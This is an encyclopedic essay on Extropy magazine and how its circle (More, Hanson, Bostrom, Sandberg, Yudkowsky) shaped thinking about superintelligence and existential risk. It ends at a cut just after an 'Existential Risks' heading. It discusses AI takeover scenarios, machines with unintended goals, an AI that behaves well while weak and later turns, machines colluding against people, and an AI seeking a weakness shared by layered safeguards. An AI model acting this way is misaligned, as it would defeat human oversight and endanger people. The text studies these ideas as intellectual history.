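# Extropy magazine's legacy for AI-risk and existential-risk thinking

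## What was Extropy, and what did its circle say about superintelligence?

*Extropy* was an American magazine of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Max More and Tom Morrow started it in California in 1988, and seventeen issues came out before print publication ended in 1996. The title is the founders' word for the opposite of entropy, meaning a system's growth in intelligence, order and vitality. The magazine has a place in the history of AI-risk thinking because it led to an institute, an email discussion list and a web edition, where several people who later shaped that thinking argued in the 1990s. They included the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg.

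Of these four, only Hanson has a byline in the contents lists for issues 2 to 17 on Reboil's wiki page for *Extropy*. The other three are connected with the mailing list and the web edition.

Both founders used adopted names. Tom Morrow is the pen name of Tom W. Bell. More signed his articles Max T. O'Connor through issue 5 and Max More from issue 6. The Observer (1995) described him as born and brought up in Bristol, England. The magazine's first issue, dated August/September 1988, had a run of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*. An archived page from the Extropy Institute (2014) describes a glossier magazine, sold in major bookstores from 1989 to late 1996.

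Sources disagree about when More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, the non-profit behind the later issues. *The Subculture* gives 1990 and names the futurist FM-2030 as a third founding member, but documents from the time point to 1992. More announced the institute's launch in issue 9, alongside version 2.0 of the group's principles. Version 2.01, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, is dated 7 August 1992 and lists More as the institute's executive director. The founders may have had an informal body two years earlier, but 1992 is the better date for the public launch.

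The institute ran conferences and hosted the Extropians email list. After 1996 the magazine continued on the web as Extropy Online. In *EXTROPY*, More (2002) relaunched it as a "Journal of Transhumanist Solutions", and it later went offline.

### The principles, and the place they left for danger

More revised the Extropian Principles several times. Version 2.5, from issue 11, came with the mnemonic "BEST DO IT SO", which the Christian Transhumanism wiki's *Extropianism* page preserves. The letters stand for boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order.

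In the 1992 wording, boundless expansion meant "Seeking more intelligence, wisdom, and personal power, an unlimited lifespan", and removing natural, social, biological and psychological limits. Dynamic optimism was confidence that people can solve their problems. More intended it as a spur to action, not as faith that things will turn out well by themselves. Spontaneous order, an idea associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is the coordination of large numbers of people through markets and customs without anyone planning the result. Extropians took this as a reason to prefer voluntary, decentralised arrangements to government control.

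These views allow for worry about technology but make it a marginal concern. Someone who treats limits as obstacles to remove will be slow to propose new ones. An optimist of More's kind looks for a solution before dwelling on the harm. And a believer in spontaneous order will distrust the central authority that most schemes for restraining a dangerous technology require.

In 1995, The Observer paraphrased the Extropian view of the hole in the ozone layer as "Don't worry. We'll fix it." More told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that environmental activists exaggerated visions of doom for their own purposes, and he proposed private ownership of the air. In the same interview, he said that people who plan to live a very long time have a selfish reason to preserve the planet. He therefore took hazards seriously, as problems for engineers and property owners to solve.

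That approach works best where people can make mistakes, notice them and try again. Markets produce good arrangements partly by letting bad ones fail. Later writers on AI came to fear that a single failure could be irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn from it and try again.

### AI in the printed issues

The magazine covered AI from early on. In issue 2, More (still O'Connor) reviewed *Mind Children*, the 1988 book in which the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast machines that would "mature into entities as complex as ourselves" (quoted in Leithauser, *No Loyalty to DNA*, 1989). Simon D. Levy wrote a long-running series on neurocomputing, covering perceptrons (an early form of neural network), self-organising networks, artificial life and genetic algorithms. Moravec contributed "Time Travel and Computing" to issue 9 and "Pigs in Cyberspace" to issue 10.

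A second group of articles dealt with uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into software. David Ross wrote on it in issue 9, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle in issue 11, and Hanson in issues 13 and 14.

No title in the lists for issues 2 to 17 presents AI as a threat, but titles are weak evidence of what articles contain. Hanson's "If Uploads Come First", in issue 13, forecasts serious disruption that its title doesn't mention. Sandberg summarises its economics in a survey chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), which More edited with the designer Natasha Vita-More. Once owners can copy a skilled mind as they copy a program, the number of such minds explodes until the cost of hardware stops the growth. The economy grows very fast, and each individual's wage falls. The disruption comes from competition among human-like workers, and no machine in the forecast has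 goals hostile to people.

Other parts of the magazine did cover danger. Issue 12 carried a forum on "nanarchy", a proposal for automated police and defence systems, with contributions from Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and the cryptographers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo. A proposal for automated defence implies a threat to defend against. Judging by the titles, the magazine covered the dangers of nanotechnology in print but not those of AI.

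### The 1998 debate on the Singularity

The fullest debate about superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human minds in nearly every field, took place on the web and the Extropians list two years after Extropy's last printed issue. It started from two older ideas.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, which could design a better one again. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, built on this in a 1993 essay that circulates online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and used the word "Singularity" for the rapid, hard-to-foresee change that would follow. He thought humans would be no more able to understand the resulting minds than goldfish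 are to understand us.

Hanson (1998) complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations on the subject wandered, so he organised a focused one for Extropy Online. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who wished then continued the discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. The invitees who sent no comment included Good, Moravec, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

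#### Bostrom: three ideas in one word

Bostrom began by taking the term apart. As More and Vita-More reprint his comment, people used "the singularity" for at least three different things:

- *Verticality*: a time at which technology develops extremely fast.
- *Superintelligence*: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- *Unpredictability*: a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

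Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom thought the first two could be true without the third, and he regretted that some people had built unpredictability into the definition. The claim that nothing can be known about the world after the Singularity is very strong. Anyone who accepted it would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because no present action would have foreseeable effects afterward.

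Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economic reasoning would explain part of their behaviour. Above all, the values of whoever created the first superintelligence would largely determine what followed, because such a mind could make the world conform to its goals. He called this the "track hypothesis", according to which the future contains a limited number of tracks, one for each set of values likely to be in charge at the start. A civilisation that gets onto one would follow it to the end, arranging matter into whatever those values rate most highly.

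Bostrom rejected the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would abandon the purpose it was given and choose a worthier one. He argued that this is at most a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share, and that a superintelligence would not want to change its most fundamental values. He saw nothing implausible in one that cared only about converting the universe into as many park benches as possible, and the only difficulty he saw was in explaining why anyone would want to build it.

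That passage already contains most of an argument for alarm. A mind can be powerful enough to remake the world, but its power doesn't ensure that its goals are worth having. (Yudkowsky, in his own comment, took the opposite view, that a superintelligence would be better placed than people to work out what is good.) Bostrom stayed calm because he also assumed that a superintelligence would have its makers' values if nobody blundered. He granted that it might get unintended values by accident, but said that this "presupposes that a serious mistake is made".

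He did not estimate how easy the mistake would be to make, though the risk depends on it. His park-bench remark covers only a builder who *wants* park benches, but a builder who wants something sensible and specifies it badly could produce a machine just as single-minded. He was calm even though he did not think superhuman AI was remote. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made the case for its arrival within the first third of the twenty-first century.

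#### Hanson: do improvements get harder?

In his own comment, Hanson disputed verticality. In the usual argument, an engineer makes itself 1% smarter, then uses the extra ability to do it again sooner, and so on without limit. This depends on the task staying equally hard, but Hanson argued that in practice people make the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so the return on further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers get more productive with practice, but at a slowing rate. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century without accelerating. Computer aids had made chip engineers much more capable, but chips kept improving at the same pace because design tasks had become harder too.

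An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a machine improves itself in steps of 1%, and the first step takes a month. If each step requires the same amount of work, a more able machine finishes it sooner, and step *n* takes 1/1.01^(*n*−1) months. The total time stays below 1/(1 − 1/1.01) = 101 months, however many steps there are. Ability doubles after about 50 months, doubles again about 25 months later, and passes every finite level before month 101.

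If the work per step also rises by 1% each time, the two effects cancel and every step takes a month. After 101 months, the machine's ability is about 2.7 times what it was at the start, which is steady compound growth with no explosion. If the work rises by 2% per step, each step takes about 1% longer than the one before. Growth is then roughly linear, and ability has only doubled by month 101.

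The same pattern holds in the more general models that Sandberg later surveyed for More and Vita-More. If knowledge *X* grows at a rate proportional to *X*^φ, it reaches infinity in a finite time when φ is greater than 1, grows exponentially when φ equals 1, and grows more slowly than that when φ is below 1. The three cases above correspond to φ of about 2, 1 and 0, so a modest difference in how quickly the problems get harder determines whether there is an explosion.

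On the list, Hanson tested this against a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which computers as able as their human designers take two years to double computer speed. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and computing power goes to infinity within a few years. Hanson replied that the world's population had tripled since 1930, and the doubling time of computer hardware had not shrunk to match. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario only to illustrate positive feedback, and that once machines could raise intelligence itself, the record of human progress would no longer be a guide.

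Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, pointed out that engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next. So far, this loop had produced exponential growth. Hanson had the stronger evidence in this exchange, since he could cite actual rates of progress and Yudkowsky could not. But all his cases involved human brains whose basic design stayed fixed, and the dispute was about what happens when that stops being true.

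Hanson also rejected the comparison of humans trying to understand a superintelligence to goldfish trying to understand people. He argued that goldfish fail because they cannot handle abstractions at all. Since humans can, and have sciences of mind to draw on, they should be able to understand much about a more capable mind. He expected the future to be only as hard to predict as usual.

#### More and Nielsen: would one machine take over?

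More had no doubt that AI would eventually reach the human level, but he questioned why machines at that level would be any better at raising intelligence further than human cognitive scientists, who had not managed it. He thought running faster would help less than people assumed, because a fast thinker must still wait for experiments to finish and for slower colleagues to reply.

Max More argued that even a real superintelligence would have to act through an economy, where it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he concluded, meaning impressive acceleration over years or decades with no sudden break.

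He made two exceptions. Physical change could come quickly if advanced nanotechnology and robotics existed before superintelligence arrived, and superintelligence would have a faster effect if it were widespread than if there were only a few such minds. The second exception matters more than he acknowledged. Software is easy to copy, as Hanson had argued about uploads in the printed magazine four years earlier, so a few superintelligences might soon become many.

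The physicist Michael Nielsen found it "highly questionable" that a "Dominant AI" would arrive, by which he meant one that seizes control of every area in which people care about being dominant. He observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President, and that very intelligent entities may lack either the wish or the capacity to run other people's lives. He also noted that humans and bacteria can both be considered the dominant species on Earth because they occupy different niches. Superintelligent machines might likewise want something that humans do not compete for.

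Nielsen's argument shows that dominance is not automatic. It is less reassuring about conflict, since humans do kill bacteria when the two compete for the same body. It is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's park benches, because a machine whose goal is to put as much matter as possible into a certain shape has no separate niche. Vinge made a similar point more lightly when he replied to Nielsen that the greatest superhumans might prefer to live on a neutron star, but there could still be "second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains".

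To judge whether the first owner of superintelligence could gain unlimited power over everyone else, Sandberg considered what this would require with any technology. The owner would need a technology that no other could stop, a lead long enough to prevent rivals from developing their own, the means to detect them if they tried, and the will to use all this despite desperate counterattacks. The United States had not managed this with nuclear weapons. Sandberg expected superintelligence to emerge among competing groups, after plenty of earlier research and prototypes, so he thought it unlikely that any one owner would dominate.

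#### Vinge's reply

Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of further technical progress, and the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than that of the past. He noticed that most of the criticism was about the second claim, whereas people he had talked to before usually doubted that machines could equal humans at all. He still leaned towards the strong version of unknowability but found a more level-headed view increasingly credible. He added that his idea did not require any quantity to become infinite.

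Vinge was blunter about the danger than most of the people he was answering. The Singularity as he understood it did not rule out side effects "such as the destruction of humanity". He expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he wrote would be "ever so much safer". His worst case was a fast transition during an arms race, in which two states each run a military programme to build a superhuman mind, convinced that whoever finishes first wins for good. They spy on one another with better and better tools, and the race shortens to a few final hours in which both take enormous chances. "That might be a real extinction event," Vinge wrote. He thought competition was the thing most likely to make the owners reckless, whereas Sandberg saw it as a check on any single owner.

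The debate that followed on the list was largely about growth rates and whether humans could understand their successors. Hanson grew frustrated, and on 16 September he conceded that he had been wrong to expect a definite theory from Vinge, who seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. By then Vinge had sent in a ranking of the possibilities and warned that betting on them was foolish. He ranked a "very hard takeoff" first, the sudden kind of transition he had hoped to avoid. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage very complex software.

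## Who turned from optimism to alarm about AI, and who did not?

Yudkowsky changed his mind more than any other participant in the 1998 debate. As a teenager in 1996, he wanted somebody to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. He now expects one built with present methods to kill everyone. Hanson, More and Sandberg heard the same arguments over the same years, often from Yudkowsky, but their views changed much less.

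### Why any superintelligence would do

In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced two of his web pages to the Extropians list, one of which gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Ten days later, in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996), he predicted the Singularity for about 2025. He credited the human brain with 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day with 10^12. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes nearly 17 doublings, or 25 years at one doubling every eighteen months. Machines would then take over the research, an early version of the scenario Hanson disputed in 1998, and computing power would go to infinity three years later.

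He admitted that the argument was "totally implausible" as it stood, and thought it could be wrong in either direction. In the message, he mentioned nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom with molecular machines, only as a lesser marvel and not as a danger.

Yudkowsky thought it was safe to hurry toward superintelligence because of a belief about morality, which he describes mainly in a set of autobiographical essays from 2008. One of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs his reasoning of 1997. If life has no meaning, in the sense that no outcome is really better than another, then every act is worth zero. That possibility therefore can't affect any choice, however likely it is, and one should act as if life has a meaning. Humans had failed for 2,500 years to discover that meaning, so a superintelligence would have to find it, and would then do what was right.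 He reasoned that anyone who objected that it might exterminate humanity was saying either that extermination was right or that nothing was, and in the second case had no grounds for objecting.

In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) concluded, "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors."

The zero term does drop out, but the argument wrongly assumes that the truth about what is right would motivate any mind that grasped it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had not noticed making this assumption. Without it, there is a third case, in which outcomes matter a great deal and a superintelligence fully understands this but wants something else. The park-bench builder that Bostrom described in 1998 was a mind of that kind.

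### The nanotechnology dispute of 1997

Yudkowsky says his optimism first weakened in "1997 or 1998". In *Raised in Technophilia*, another of the 2008 essays, he recalls a debate about whether attack would beat defence once people had nanotechnology. When others spoke of unassailable walls of diamond-like material, he replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon. By the end of the debate, he had noticed for the first time that the survival of all intelligent life from Earth was at risk. He doesn't say where the debate took place or whom he was arguing with.

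The argument very probably took place on the Extropians list in late August 1997, with Sandberg as his main opponent. The thread was called "Goo prophylaxis", after "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines that consumes whatever it touches. No document links the essay to the thread, but the date fits, as do the details about diamond walls and nuclear weapons.

Sandberg contended that "defense is easier" and sketched an artificial immune system with a diamond skin, sealed internal compartments, and patrolling devices that would find and destroy infected compartments. Yudkowsky (1997) asked him to imagine a city protected this way in a sea of hostile goo. He argued that if the goo could destroy one compartment, it could destroy the next, a process he called "destruction by induction". Even if both sides lost equal amounts, the city would run out first. He considered several ways defence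 might still win, such as a city that regrows into the gaps faster than the goo does, and concluded that most needed exotic technology. Two days later, he insisted that an adequate defence must survive nuclear attack, because an attacker would use nuclear weapons.

They also disagreed about how to settle such a question. Sandberg (1997) asked for hard calculations and warned that an "imaginary ultra-danger" could frighten people into authoritarian solutions. He then estimated how much ordinary rock machines would have to process to build an atomic bomb. The bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium-235, and rock holds about 2 grams of uranium per tonne, of which 0.72% is uranium-235. Sandberg calculated 7,000 tonnes of rock and guessed that the job would take a week. His figures actually give about 700,000 tonnes, a hundred times more, which would have helped his case. Yudkowsky asked how anyone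 could make quantitative comparisons between systems that didn't exist.

Bostrom, who also took part, suggested that people overestimate huge disasters but underestimate far larger ones, or fail to see that these may be millions of times worse. Sandberg replied that he knew of little evidence for this and would love to be proven wrong. A few days later Bostrom (1997) told the list that he planned to use material from the discussion in a paper on nanotechnology and strategy.

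The 2008 essay makes the other side sound complacent, but Sandberg agreed that nanotechnology would be dangerous and said he was designing a defence that was strong enough, not invulnerable. The essay also goes directly from the debate to the decision to build AI first, although Yudkowsky proposed other remedies in 1997. His *NANO: Directive of Evacuation* proposed keeping nanotechnology secret until everyone who wished to leave the Earth had gone. His *NANO: Lessons learned* recommended immune systems and evacuation capsules, but not AI.

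### AI first

By late 1998, Yudkowsky saw AI as the remedy for the dangers of nanotechnology. He told another list member, Billy Brown, that he was in a hurry "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists", and that he would trust an AI over any human being. Brown didn't trust any single being with unlimited power and preferred a large community of near-equals who could restrain one another. In January 1999, Yudkowsky wrote in *Major Technologies* that humanity's main hope of survival was "a quick kill via AI", meaning a superintelligence that arrived before anyone could release grey goo.

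That March he defended the plan against den Otter, a list member who was already alarmed about AI. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, considered any "Power", the list's term for a superhuman mind, an unacceptable threat unless it was oneself, because nobody could predict it. He wanted to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself. Yudkowsky (1999), under the same heading, answered that den Otter had at most a one in a hundred chance of being the one human to do so, and that waiting made a catastrophic war much more likely. He preferred to risk an AI, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile.

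His argument comes down to comparing the chance that an early superintelligence is benevolent (*b*) with the chance of surviving if it comes late (*s*). Rushing is better whenever *b* is greater than *s*. Yudkowsky put *s* so low that even a low *b* would exceed it.

This doesn't fit Yudkowsky's later recollection in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, also from 2008, that until 2000 he had assumed progress towards superintelligence to be "a pure good without a hint of danger". In March 1999 he had granted that an AI might be hostile and argued that people should build it anyway. In June he went further, writing in *Re: Indestructable Humans, Libertarian migrations, etc.* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that if one side in a war created a superhuman intelligence, the intelligence would "very rapidly become its own side".

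### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out how to win the race by building a "seed AI", a program that would at first be less able than a person but would start an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. Yudkowsky wanted one by 2010, preferably by 2005, and thought volunteers around the world should develop it as open-source software. He also proposed a non-profit to fund the work. He thought AI's supporters should oppose or evade any attempt by governments to regulate it, and he considered moving the project to Australia or China.

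Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in July 2000. In a note added to the plan, he wrote that the institute had already dropped the open-source method in favour of a private research team. The institute began as an attempt to build a superintelligence quickly, but it is now known for warning against superintelligence.

Around the same time, Yudkowsky began working on how to give an AI a morality. He called the goal Friendly AI, meaning an AI built so that its goals are good for humanity and stay that way. At first he treated it as a contingency plan, "for the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". By his own account, having this plan made it easier to doubt his old belief, since he could admit a 10% chance of error, then a 20% chance, without giving up the whole project. It also let him put off rethinking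 his strategy. He still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money, and even in 2002 he thought the 1997 plan might have worked.

Yudkowsky gave up the old belief some time after that. He had earlier treated Friendliness as a contingency, but in May 2004 *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* described it as "the objective or thing-we're-trying-to-do".

In 1999 he already believed much of what he later feared. He expected machine intelligence to grow suddenly and its makers to lose control of it. As long as he thought such a mind would discover what was right and do it, he saw losing control as harmless and perhaps desirable. Once he stopped thinking so, both expectations became reasons for alarm.

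The argument for developing AI before nanotechnology persisted among people who never held his moral theory. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's 2002 recommendation of superintelligence as a protection against other threats, although it "has its own dangers".

### Hanson and the debate of 2008

Hanson doubted that the growth would be sudden. In September 1998, Yudkowsky told him in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that they could argue either about the workings of a specific AI or by "battling analogies, which is basically unresolvable". They still had no specific AI to discuss when they resumed the debate ten years later on the blog Overcoming Bias.

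Hanson imagined a company that asks investors to fund an "UberTool". It claims to have found a set of tools that improve one another, where tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. The company plans to keep the tools to itself until they are good enough to take over one industry after another. Hanson pointed out that such loops are common. When they are short and strong, their tools can improve very fast for a while, but the burst usually runs out. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He therefore thought that investors should want strong evidence before believing that one firm had found the next, and that anyone who expected a single AI project to outgrow the rest of the world should want the same.

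Yudkowsky replied, much as he had in 1998, that an AI able to raise its own intelligence would break the pattern. He also cited human evolution as evidence, because human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build cities.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other about speed, and their disagreement also affects how much an AI's goals matter. Hanson expected useful knowledge to consist of many small pieces that competitors copy, buy and sell. He therefore thought that no project would get far ahead and that a machine with bad goals would face many others of similar power. If Yudkowsky was right about the speed, the first machine might have no rival, and a single failure could be irreversible.

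### More and the proactionary principle

Yudkowsky never stopped supporting technology in general. In *Raised in Technophilia* he cites estimates that the FDA's slow approvals prevent about 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful medicines but cause between 20,000 and 120,000 by delaying good ones.

In the mid-2000s, More turned this kind of reasoning into a rule, the proactionary principle. He formulated it as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which favours restricting a technology that may do serious harm even before the evidence is conclusive. More's principle requires people who propose a restriction to weigh its drawbacks, including the benefits it would prevent, against the harm, using the best available evidence. According to Metanexus' *More, Max*, he was concerned that technological power was outrunning people's usual ways of thinking about the future.

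The principle doesn't settle what to do about superintelligence. Someone who thinks extinction is likely can apply it and conclude that nobody should build one. Max More reaches the opposite conclusion because he expects gradual change and less danger. Those expectations have hardly changed since he predicted a "Surge" in 1998. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him expecting "a Surge which might trail off". In 2025 his newsletter *Extropic Thoughts* carried "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. He expects the brakes to be economic, organisational and psychological, and he still questions whether human-level AI would lead straight to superintelligence.

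If anything, Max More has become more cautious about predicting dates. Giulio Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More doubts language models will lead to superintelligence and expects regulation and culture to slow the adoption of new technology. Prisco, an old friend of More's from the Extropians list, has become less cautious and now expects rapid progress.

### The debate of 9 January 2026

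More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated the matter online in January 2026. Vita-More's Human+ AI Project organised the unmoderated event and has published a recording. Prisco's account, Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), is openly partisan, since he places himself "in the hardline pro-AI camp". An unsigned summary, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), quotes the speakers at greater length, including Yudkowsky telling the others, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences."

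More argued that not building AI also kills people, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and an advanced AI might cure it. The strength of this argument depends on how likely AI is to cause extinction. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, from all causes. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to roughly as many deaths among people now alive, on average, as a 0.75% chance of extinction. Somebody who puts the risk at 1% therefore has little reason to wait more than a year or so, even if waiting removes the risk entirely, while Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is nearly certain, should accept a delay of many decades if that would make AI safe.

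Max More added that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could stop AI development, and that such a regime would be an existential threat to human freedom. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb data centres in a country that broke the ban. Earlier, in *The Plan to Singularity*, he had looked for ways around the regulators.

On whether people can control an AI's goals, More asked why many systems with different training should all turn against humanity. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly, would look to its victims "just like something with a single objective". This addresses the case of one machine that has many objectives, but it is a weaker reply to Brown's 1998 hope that many separate minds would restrain one another. Machines could, however, also make deals with one another that leave people out.

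Yudkowsky objected more fundamentally to "black box" methods, in which developers train a system without understanding how it works inside. He thought any superintelligence built this way would be about equally dangerous, whether or not it was a language model. He had once hoped to design a Friendly AI from scratch, on principles its makers understood, but he now regards that project as a failure.

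Sandberg defended the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, which stacks imperfect safeguards so that one layer covers the holes in another. For example, if five safeguards each stopped 90% of failures and worked independently, one failure in 100,000 would get past all five. But an intelligent machine looking for a way out would search for a weakness that all five share, so the safeguards would no longer fail independently. Sandberg conceded that the system would fail eventually and asked whether people could build enough layers. The answer depends partly on the speed of takeoff, because people can repair a layer only if they get another chance. Yudkowsky would not settle for approximate safety. He compared studying an AI's inner workings to playing a game against an alien whose mind the player has learned to read, but who is cleverer than the player and keeps getting cleverer.

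Bostrom made famous the best-known illustration of the danger, a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips. But according to Prisco, two of the speakers, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, said they might have thought of it first. The Stellar Moments summary mentions only Yudkowsky's claim, and neither account cites a dated text that would show who was first. In Yudkowsky's version, nobody wants paperclips. The makers lose control of the machine's goals altogether, and the most efficient way to satisfy the goals it ends up with happens to be making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. That makes the example more worrying than Bostrom's park benches.

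Vita-More recommended "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to the machines' preferences as well as their own, and she favoured merging with AI over fearing it. Yudkowsky's views were closest to the others' on improving human minds. Sandberg has long championed uploading, and Yudkowsky thought that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads might safely make themselves more intelligent by altering one upload at a time and watching the results. He argued that many humans start out friendly and that others can check whether they have become smarter. He saw no comparable way to tell whether an AI that says the right things while it is weak will still be on humanity's side when it is far more intelligent.

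## How did existential risk move from transhumanist groups to universities?

Bostrom did more than anyone else who argued on the Extropians list to turn human extinction into a subject for university research. He began in 1998, while a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, by founding a second transhumanist organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, with the British utilitarian philosopher David Pearce. In *Announcement* (Bostrom, 1998), he told the list on 2 February that the aim was "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". The association would publish a Journal of Transhumanism, hold conferences, and make the public aware of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies involved.

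The founders also wanted an organisation for transhumanists of every political view. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), they hoped to escape the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier groups. The sociologist James Hughes, who later ran the association, wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002) that the Extropy Institute had a stigma as an "elitist, kooky cult" built around one man's thinking. Hughes was promoting a competing kind of transhumanism, but he had some evidence about the group's politics and make-up from an early 2002 poll of Extropians list members, in which 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists and more than 80% were men.

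### The Declaration and the Extropian Principles

Many of the same people worked on both groups' texts. Bostrom (1998) posted *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, a draft statement for the new World Transhumanist Association, on 27 March. He thanked More, Sandberg and Vita-More for their comments, along with den Otter, the list member who feared any superhuman mind other than his own. More and Sandberg also contributed to the association's long FAQ. The association credits close to a hundred people from the two organisations with later work on the FAQ, and Yudkowsky gave editorial help with version 2.0.

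The draft kept the central Extropian beliefs that technology could remove limits such as ageing, that people had a moral right to use it on themselves, and that openness to new technology was wiser than prohibition. It differed from Extropian thinking in its politics and its treatment of danger.

Bostrom's draft called transhumanism "politically neutral". A list member writing as "T0Morrow", almost certainly Extropy's co-founder Tom Morrow, objected that transhumanists would have to condemn a movement that banned scientific research. He suggested saying only that they supported no particular politician, party or platform. Bostrom adopted that wording in his reply, which separated the new association from Extropian politics. Morrow had also complained that the text stated policy rather than principle, so Bostrom proposed calling it a declaration. Bostrom's revision still said that most transhumanists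 believed in the free market, but the version Hughes prints omits that clause. On 8 April, in *Transhumanist Declaration* (Bostrom, 1998), Bostrom told the list that the text was online.

Bostrom already warned about extinction in the March draft. After cautioning that technophobia and needless bans might deprive humanity of enormous benefits, he added that "it would also be tragic if intelligent life went extinct" through a disaster or war involving advanced technology.

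More's principles from the same years contain nothing similar. In version 2.6, from 1995, he attacked an environmentalism that "hallucinates catastrophe" and issues "irresponsible doomsday predictions". He dropped that passage from version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), which Hughes dates to 2000 but which carries a 1998 copyright notice. In version 3.0 he favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but also "surging ahead", and he never mentioned extinction. The dangers he described were forms of coercion: the suppression of ideas, control over other people and concentrations of power.

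Extropians did discuss catastrophe, but their official principles left it out. Hughes overstated the case when he concluded that they "generally dismiss any talk of catastrophic possibilities". List members had argued at length about grey goo in 1997, and More had commented on the draft that contained the extinction sentence. More also thanked Bostrom for comments on version 3.0 of the principles, subtitled "A Transhumanist Declaration".

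The Declaration did not single out AI, and neither did Bostrom's discussion of extinction in *What is Transhumanism?* (1998). The surviving text, which was lightly revised, lists superintelligent machines and the extinction of intelligent life as separate possible developments, and names weapons, germs and nanotechnology as the dangers. A postscript from September 2001 calls planning to minimise such risks "a central concern". Bostrom later moved further from More's dynamic optimism, writing in *Transhumanist Values* that "Transhumanism does not entail technological optimism."

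### Hughes and the case for government

Hughes brought a social democrat's politics to the movement. In *Why democratic transhumanism*, Hughes (2001) told the Extropians list that liberty, equality and solidarity were all means to the fullest use of human abilities. From November 2001, he helped turn the association from a loose network into a formal body. It elected a board with Bostrom as chair, incorporated in Connecticut and recruited local groups. By March 2002 it had 1,500 basic members, and the Extropy Institute had affiliated with it after a tense start. Members had voted to denounce doctrines of racial supremacy after Hughes exposed a neo-Nazi site in a ring of linked transhumanist websites.

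At the end of that year, *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) argued that transhumanists should want an active state. Hughes thought that only governments could provide the necessary protection against catastrophe. Libertarians might propose making nanotechnology firms insure themselves against the harm they cause, so that high premiums would discourage recklessness, but Hughes asked what policy could cover the accidental destruction of the biosphere. Insurance works only if somebody is left to make a claim and the insurer can pay it. He also reported that such scenarios had already moved Max More away from libertarianism and towards preventive government policies. This is hard to reconcile with Hughes's complaint nine months earlier that Extropians dismissed catastrophe.

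Hughes also argued that regulation would protect technology from its opponents. Voters who had to choose between an uncontrolled market and a ban might choose the ban, so the state should require proof that enhancements were safe before anyone used them. He wanted national health insurance to cover genetic and other enhancements, because otherwise the rich could buy their children longer lives and better minds. He expected AI and nanotechnology to put many people out of work, so he proposed a guaranteed income.

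### "Existential Risks"

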